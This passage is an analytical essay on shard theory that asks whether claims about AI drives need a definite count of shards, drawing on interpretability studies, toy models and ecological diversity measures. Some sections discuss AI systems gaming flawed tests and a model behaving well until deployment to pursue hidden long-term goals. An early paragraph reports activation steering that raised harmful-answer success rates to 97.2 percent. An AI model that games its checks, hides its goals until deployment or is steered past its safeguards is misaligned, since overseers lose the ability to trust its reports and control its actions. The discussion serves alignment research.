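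The unshared parts of the spontaneous and instructed vectors have different effects. The spontaneous vectors led to more varied wording. The instructed vectors differed from the spontaneous ones in a similar way for all ten values, as if the instructions added one general tendency to comply. Steering another model along this common difference raised the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers from 13.3 to 97.2 percent on one test. One might call this tendency a compliance shard that works alongside whichever value shard the instruction names, though Han and colleagues don't describe it that way.

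They also sorted individual neurons into shared, spontaneous-only and instructed-only groups, placing a neuron in a group if its output was within 30 degrees of an axis for that group. All three groups had members, but this is weak evidence for the groups because a random direction in the plane they used has a one-in-six chance of falling into each one. With a 45-degree cutoff, the chance would be one in four. Amplifying the shared neurons often increased the expression of a value more than amplifying the others did, which is stronger evidence for the shared group.

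Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, looked for neurons specific to particular values. They took 12 Chinese social values, including patriotism, justice and the rule of law, and recorded how often each neuron was active as four models processed 6,000 stories about each value. They ranked the neurons by specificity, from those equally active for all 12 values to those active for only one, and kept the most specific 1.5 percent for stories in English and 2 percent for stories in Chinese.

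Switching off a value's neurons usually reduced the model's support for that value more than for others, so the groups are partly separate. But a neuron could belong to several groups. The groups for justice and the rule of law overlapped heavily, and switching off either affected support for the other. The groups overlapped more with the Chinese stories. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the richness of the language, but the looser cut-off, which admitted a third more neurons, may be part of the reason.

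### Who chose the number?

In each of these studies, the number of drives found depends largely on a choice the researchers made. The values came from lists of 10 and 12, and the misbehaviours from a list of eight. The persona latents and attention heads were taken from the top of a ranking. This was sensible, because the researchers wanted to find parts that matter and didn't need to know how many there were.

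Studies that measure dimensions come a little closer to counting. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that the ten main directions held 60 to 70 percent of the information about misalignment in a model that reads images and text. The information is concentrated, but capturing 90 percent of it would take more than ten directions. Nadaf calculated an effective number of directions, which counts a direction for less when it contributes less. This number was 3.55 for a persona structure built from the weight changes of three misaligned models, compared with 7.12 for a random structure of the same size. The method could have returned anything from one to eight, so the result partly reflects the data, but Nadaf chose the ceiling of eight. The 3.55 also measures how spread out the structure is across directions, not how many separate things it contains.

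The model with five names and five languages would make a better test, because its trainers know how many links they taught it. Researchers could train other copies with one, two or ten links and apply parameter decomposition to each without specifying the number of links in advance. If the number of new components rose in step with the number of links, that would be the first good evidence that a method can count learned influences in a language model. Researchers could then replace German and Spanish with two dialects of German to test how similar two links have to be before the method counts them as one.

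## Which claims of shard theory need a definite number of shards?

Even if we could reliably count learned influences, we might learn little about shard theory. A reader told Chan that much of the theory seemed obvious. Chan agreed that one part was, the claim that an agent consists of "policy fragments", each covering some of the situations it meets. But he didn't think this claim favoured shard theory over its rivals. He said one can cut almost any agent's behaviour into fragments, including that of a rational agent with a single fixed goal.

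We could say that a shopper who always buys the cheapest bread has a Monday shard and a Saturday shard, or one shard for loaves and another for rolls. Each is active in some contexts and influences her decisions there, so each fits the short definition. But we learn nothing about her from either division except that she likes cheap bread.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations*, accept the same consequence for their own account of what drives AI systems. They point out that one can describe any AI as a collection of motivations, each a motivation to take exactly the action that the AI takes in one context. They find this helpful because it lets them describe goals and rote habits in the same terms. That is a reasonable aim for a modelling language, but if a description fits every possible agent, the fact that it fits a particular one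 is no evidence about what is inside that agent.

Chan gave one reply himself. Shard theorists also say that shards have different aims, such as getting juice, ice cream or sweets. The Monday and Saturday shards both aim at low prices, so on this reading they are one shard. This version of the theory makes a stronger claim, which could turn out to be false, and Chan said it was the part of the theory that didn't match his own inner experience. It also makes the number of shards depend on the number of aims. Counting aims, like counting contexts, requires deciding how alike two of them must be to count as the same.

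A commenter on Udell's overview replied differently, arguing that the theory limits what we should expect people to do. In experiments, people have obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. The commenter attributed this to shards for deference that similar situations had strengthened in the past. A dog or a bright blue painting doesn't have this effect, and shard theorists would have no explanation if normal people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. Pope and Turner ruled out a shard for timidity around sunflowers in much the same way. This is a decent answer to the charge that the theory is empty, but it works equally well whether deference is one shard or several.

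Kaj Sotala, who has written a series of essays on the mind as a collection of subagents, was willing to do without fixed boundaries between them. He conceded to Chan that "subagent" may not pick out a natural category, so what counts as one depends on where one draws the lines. Later in his series he moved towards vaguer words like "subsystems" and "parts". Shard theorists could make the same concession if their claims would still hold. Lang (2023), in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, recommends judging the theory's related claims separately, and some of them hold up much better than others without fixed boundaries between shards.

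### Splitting a shard in two

We can test whether a claim needs a definite number of shards by describing one shard as two identical halves, without changing the agent, and checking whether the claim's predictions change. If they do, we have to determine whether there is one shard or two before using the claim.

Chan's summary includes a toy model that can be used to try this. Each shard has a logit, and the agent acts on one shard at a time. The softmax function turns the logits into the probability of acting on each shard. If the baby has a juice shard and a shard for the friendly adult, both with a logit of 1, she acts on each half the time.

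If we describe the juice shard as two identical shards, each with a logit of 1, there are three shards with equal logits, and two of them recommend juice. The model now predicts that the baby will go for the juice two thirds of the time, although only our list of her shards has changed. We can bring the prediction back to one half by lowering the logit of each copy to about 0.31 (1 minus the natural logarithm of 2). But we would have no reason to choose 0.31 unless we already knew that the two copies were halves of one shard.

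The problem disappears if the shards' influences add together. Suppose shards contribute to the logits of actions, and the juice shard adds 1 to the logit for reaching for juice. If we instead count it as two shards that add 0.5 each, or four that add 0.25 each, the total is still 1.

Whether a claim needs a count depends partly on how shards combine, which the theory leaves open. Turner seems to have had something like addition in mind. In a comment on Anthis's essay, *Unpacking "Shard Theory" as Hunch, Question, Theory, and Insight* (2022), he described a possible "going right" component of a maze-solving agent, which would increase the logits of certain actions. Influences do add in the last step of most neural networks, which is a weighted sum, but earlier steps needn't be additive.

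### Context and history

Turner gave an informal prediction about a "going right" component as an example. Suppose training always starts an agent on the left of a maze, with the exit somewhere in the right half. He expected that the agent wouldn't search for the exit in every context, because it might also have learned to go right. One could test this by putting the exit on the left. Describing the tendency to go right as two half-tendencies wouldn't change the prediction of where the agent ends up.

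A slightly different claim, that agents contain several shards, fails without a rule for what counts as one shard, because splitting turns an agent with one shard into an agent with two. The claim avoids this problem if it means that the agent pursues different things in different contexts, which is how people usually argue for it.

Predictions from reinforcement history don't need a definite number of shards either. If a child's parents have rewarded her for obeying adults in uniform, we can expect her to obey a stranger in uniform without knowing whether the habit is one shard or several.

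Chan gives an example in which the number of parts is unusually clear but still doesn't matter much. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The networks represent numbers as waves of a few key frequencies. Nanda's own network used five. Chan looked at four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting points. Three used four frequencies and one used three. A network without attention may use up to 50.

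The same training had led these networks to different mechanisms. Chan raised this as a difficulty for shard theorists, who think that one can reliably shape an agent's final values by planning its rewards, and sometimes that agents with different designs will end up with similar values. It is a difficulty if the mechanisms generalise differently. But the networks were all learning the same sums, and someone could have predicted that they would learn to add without knowing how many frequencies they would use. The claim about similar values is also about what agents would choose, so it could be true of two agents even if one had four parts and the other had fifty.

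### Bargaining and coalitions

In *Shard Theory*, Udell models large, intelligent shards as players in a negotiation, with some shared and some conflicting interests. His example is a person who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. A coalition of shards keeps the alcoholic shard inactive by avoiding cues that would activate it, but when the person encounters one anyway, that shard takes over.

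A standard rule in game theory for two-party bargains, due to John Nash, is to choose the outcome that makes the product of the parties' gains as large as possible. Suppose a juice shard and a family shard have to divide a free hour, and each gains in proportion to its time. If the juice shard gets a fraction x of the hour, the product is x(1 − x), which is largest at one half, so each shard gets 30 minutes. If we count the juice shard as two, the product becomes x · x · (1 − x), which is largest at two thirds, so juice gets 40 minutes. A majority vote is even more sensitive to the count, because the two juice shards would outvote the family shard every time.

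Adding an exact copy of a shard doesn't affect other bargains. Udell suggests that moral philosophy may come from shards looking for one policy that suits all of them, each in the contexts where it is active. A policy that suits a shard also suits its copy, so the copy rules out no further policies. In his law student example, the student's other shards block the best law school while they "still have a veto", and a copy of one of them would block only what the original already blocks.

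Such cases may not need several bargainers. One reader pointed out that an agent with a single utility function would also avoid law school or heroin if it expected them to change its goals, because it would then do less for the goals it has now. Another doubted that shards play sophisticated games at all, and thought an AI would more likely preserve its values through a single planning shard, or several that merge into one. The drinker is better evidence for conflict, since a steady goal wouldn't normally produce both the binges and the precautions. But the case doesn't show how many shards are in the coalition, because the wishes to be healthy, to keep a job and not to upset one's family could be three shards or one.

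The count matters for what Udell hopes to get from the theory. If an AI acquired some shards for human values along with many alien ones, he writes, the human ones would be "our representatives on the inside", and would bargain for what we care about as the AI grew more capable. Even a small fraction of the combined utility function would be worth a great deal. Under a rule that gives every shard an equal share, one human shard among 99 others gets 1 percent. If the same shard is counted as ten, the human side gets 10 out of 109, or about 9 percent. But relabelling a circuit doesn't change how much of the future we secure. If the hope is sound, it must rest on how strongly the human values influence the AI's decisions, with each half of a divided shard having half its influence.

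This still doesn't settle when a collection of reflexes becomes a party to negotiations. One critic complained that the theory begins with reflexes ("if there's a diamond nearby, go to it") and ends with rational agents making deals, with little explanation of what happens in between. A bargaining model that needs a list of players can't be applied during that intermediate stage, when it is unclear whether there are any players.

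### Agentic shards taking control

Chan used his softmax model to explain how agentic shards might come to dominate. If a health shard keeps someone away from the sweet shop, nothing reinforces the sweets shard, while the health shard keeps growing. In the model, the logits of agentic shards keep rising and those of the other shards don't, so the probability of following the other shards falls towards zero.

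Suppose there is one agentic shard, with a rising logit, and ten reflexes whose logits stay at 0. The agentic shard gets half the control when its logit reaches 2.3. If an observer counts the reflexes as twenty, it needs a logit of 3.0 instead. At a logit of 7, the agentic shard has 99 percent of the control by the first count and 98 percent by the second. The count therefore slightly changes when the takeover is predicted to happen, but not the outcome.

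The count matters more when two agentic shards compete. If both logits rise at the same rate, the ratio between their shares of control never changes. An observer who counts one of the shards as two will predict that its side keeps two thirds of the control indefinitely, while an observer who counts each shard once will predict a tie. So the claim that agentic shards will take control still holds if one shard is counted as two, at least in the long run, but the claim that a particular shard will take most of the control may not.

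### Training that strengthens one drive over its rivals

Mallen and Shlegeris give the most developed recent account of how training selects among drives. They describe selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations within an AI that influence its actions and that particular contexts can activate. This definition is almost the same as the short definition of a shard. They also borrow an example from Turner, a circuit that grabs trash when trash appears near the centre of the visual field. A pattern is selected if it gains influence. To predict which patterns will be selected, they ask how much influence a pattern would have, once the AI is in use, because of the actions it favours.

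They take the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a second model that judges its work. Some of the tests are wrong. A motivation to pass only the correct ones would earn less than the maximum, so training puts it at a disadvantage. Several different sets of motivations could earn the maximum. The AI might seek reward itself. It might want to be deployed so that it can pursue some long-term goal. Or it might have what they call a kludge of narrower motivations, such as one for passing tests and one for pleasing the judge, in the right proportions.

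Udell's negotiating shards would need a definite list of players, but training doesn't need a list of drives. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each step changes a weight θ by

Δθ = η · R · ∂ log P / ∂θ

Here η is the step size, R is the reward and P is the probability the agent gave to the action it took. The last factor is how quickly log P changes as the weight changes. The formula contains no term for shards, so each weight changes by the same amount whether we group a thousand weights into one shard or into twenty subshards. The claim that training strengthens a drive for juice and weakens competing drives therefore doesn't need a definite number of shards.

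Building a second copy of a circuit is different from relabelling. Suppose the baby chooses juice half the time, a single adjustable number sets the logit for juice, and both the step size and the reward are 1. One rewarded sip raises the logit by 0.5. If the logit is instead the sum of two adjustable numbers, each rises by 0.5 and the logit rises by 1, so she learns twice as fast. In Chan's model, where the agent follows one shard at a time, two half-shards split the credit for the sip and the logit of each rises by only 0.25, so she learns more slowly. The number of adjustable parts can therefore speed up learning or slow it down. But this is a difference between networks that anyone can find by inspecting the weights, and it doesn't depend on where an observer thinks one shard ends.

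Boundaries do come back when Mallen and Shlegeris measure influence. They suggest, as an illustration, removing a pattern and calculating how far the action probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the juice shard adds 2 to the logit for juice, and the alternative has a logit of 0:

| What one removes | Probability of juice afterwards | Influence (KL divergence) |
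|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% | 0 |
| Half the juice shard | 73% | 0.08 |
| The whole juice shard | 50% | 0.43 |

The influences of the two halves come to about 0.17, well short of 0.43. A rival pattern with an influence of 0.2 would rank below the juice shard but above each of its halves. To say which pattern in a network is most influential, we therefore first have to decide what counts as one pattern. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that the usual ways of removing something, such as setting weights to zero, don't clearly correspond to anything meaningful.

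They also mention an argument that depends on counting possible goals rather than the shards in one agent. Very many long-term goals would give an AI a reason to behave well until it is deployed, and far fewer motivations consist of seeking reward or something close to it, so perhaps an AI is more likely to have one of those long-term goals. This argument fails the splitting test unless we weight the goals by probability. We can divide the goal of making paperclips into making large ones and making small ones, and keep dividing for as long as we like. The argument needs a reason other than the number of goals on a list for giving each goal a particular prior probability.

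A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), keeps cognitive patterns as its units and explains that it matters which of them is behind an AI's behaviour, because patterns that lead to the same actions in training may lead to very different ones later. An AI that cheats on tests because it has picked up a few narrow habits is unlikely to carry out some unprecedented plan, whereas one that seeks reward in general might. Making this distinction requires telling different drives apart, but it doesn't require counting two identical halves of a drive separately, since they will behave identically in deployment too. The follow-up also notes that the model leaves out reflection, which may turn out to be the main source of an AI's motivations. If so, bargaining could matter more than selection, and it would be harder to avoid asking how many parties there are.

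### Would a graded number do?

Ecologists have a similar problem with species. The simplest measure of diversity is the number of species present, which makes a community of six kinds of barnacle as diverse as a community of six utterly different animals. It also jumps whenever a taxonomist decides that one species is really two. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring Diversity*, propose a family of measures that take account of how common each species is and how alike the species are. One member of the family is

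D = 1 / Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The sum runs over every pair of species, including each species paired with itself. Here pᵢ is the share of the community that belongs to species i, and Zᵢⱼ is the similarity of species i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. The sum is the average similarity of two individuals picked at random. D is an "effective number", which means that if S species are equally common and have nothing in common, D equals S.

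We could try the same thing with shards. Suppose three shards have 50, 25 and 25 percent of the influence on an agent's decisions. If all three are distinct, the sum is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375, and D is 2.67. If the second and third are half alike, D is 2.29. If they are identical, D is 2, the same as if we had counted them as one shard with half the influence.

Leinster and Cobbold prove in general that merging two identical species never changes the measure. Splitting a species into identical copies is the reverse of this, so D passes the splitting test by design. Splitting it into near-copies changes the measure only slightly. In their example, a species that makes up 60 percent of a community turns out to be two species with 30 percent each. A measure that depends only on the most dominant species doubles from 1.67 to 3.33 if one treats the two new species as having nothing in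 common, but rises only to about 1.75 if their similarity is set at 0.9.

There are still choices to make. The formula above is one of a range of measures, which differ in a setting called q. A low q gives rare species nearly as much importance as common ones, and a high q lets the dominant ones decide. The formula for D is the case where q is 2. For the three imaginary shards, the results are:

| Similarity of the second and third shards | q = 0 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
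|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 2.29 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Leinster and Cobbold's advice is to plot the whole range and not to rely on one value.

The similarities matter more than q, and there is no standard way to set them. Leinster's later book, *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), points out that choosing how similar two species are amounts to choosing the diversity of a community made up equally of both. Setting the similarity of two shards at one half, for example, means counting an equal pair of them as 1.33 shards. Treating all species as wholly distinct is also a choice, the book adds, and it can greatly change the result. When Leinster and Cobbold compared the gut microbes of a lean child and an overweight mother without considering similarity, they needed a scale that went up to 250. With genetic similarities, both people's results lay between 1.22 and 1.28.

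Nobody had sorted the microbes into species, but one can still estimate D by comparing individual microbes, because D depends only on the average similarity of random pairs. Someone studying an agent could similarly pick pairs of decisions and compare the computations behind them, without dividing the network into shards. They would need a similarity measure that stays between 0 and 1, though, and cosine similarity is negative for gradients that point in opposite directions.

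A graded number would suit some of the claims better than a whole one. In Chan's model, with one agentic shard and ten reflexes that have nothing in common, D starts at 11 when all the logits are 0. It falls to 3.6 when the agentic shard has half the control, and to 1.1 when its logit reaches 5. Chan wasn't sure whether a maturing agent's shards fight for power or merge. D would fall either way, because a power grab makes the shares of control more unequal and a merger makes the shards more similar. If two equal shards merged, D would go from 2 towards 1 even if their shares stayed the same.

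D would be less useful in bargaining. If a shard is split in two and each half gets a vote, the halves can outvote a rival whatever the value of D. To rule this out, one would have to know that votes are weighted by influence, and then the influences would be enough without D.

Leinster and Cobbold respond to the complaint that their similarities are subjective by agreeing that diversity is subjective, because it depends on which characteristics one cares about. One community can be more diverse than another genetically but less diverse functionally. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly argues that nobody can measure the goal-directedness of agents objectively. I think Leinster and Cobbold's approach is the more useful model for shards, since two observers who state the same similarities and the same q will get the same number from the same data.

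But they would first need the data, and the shares are as much of a problem as the similarities. Suppose the juice shard, with an influence of 0.43, has one rival, a family shard that is just as influential in its own contexts. Their shares are equal and D is 2. If the two halves of the juice shard are measured separately, they get 0.08 each. The juice side's share then drops to 28 percent and D falls to 1.67, even though the halves are identical and the formula treats them as identical. This happens because KL divergence doesn't add up across the parts of a shard. Changes in the logit would add up in this example (1 for each half and 2 for the whole), but only because the example assumes that influences add.
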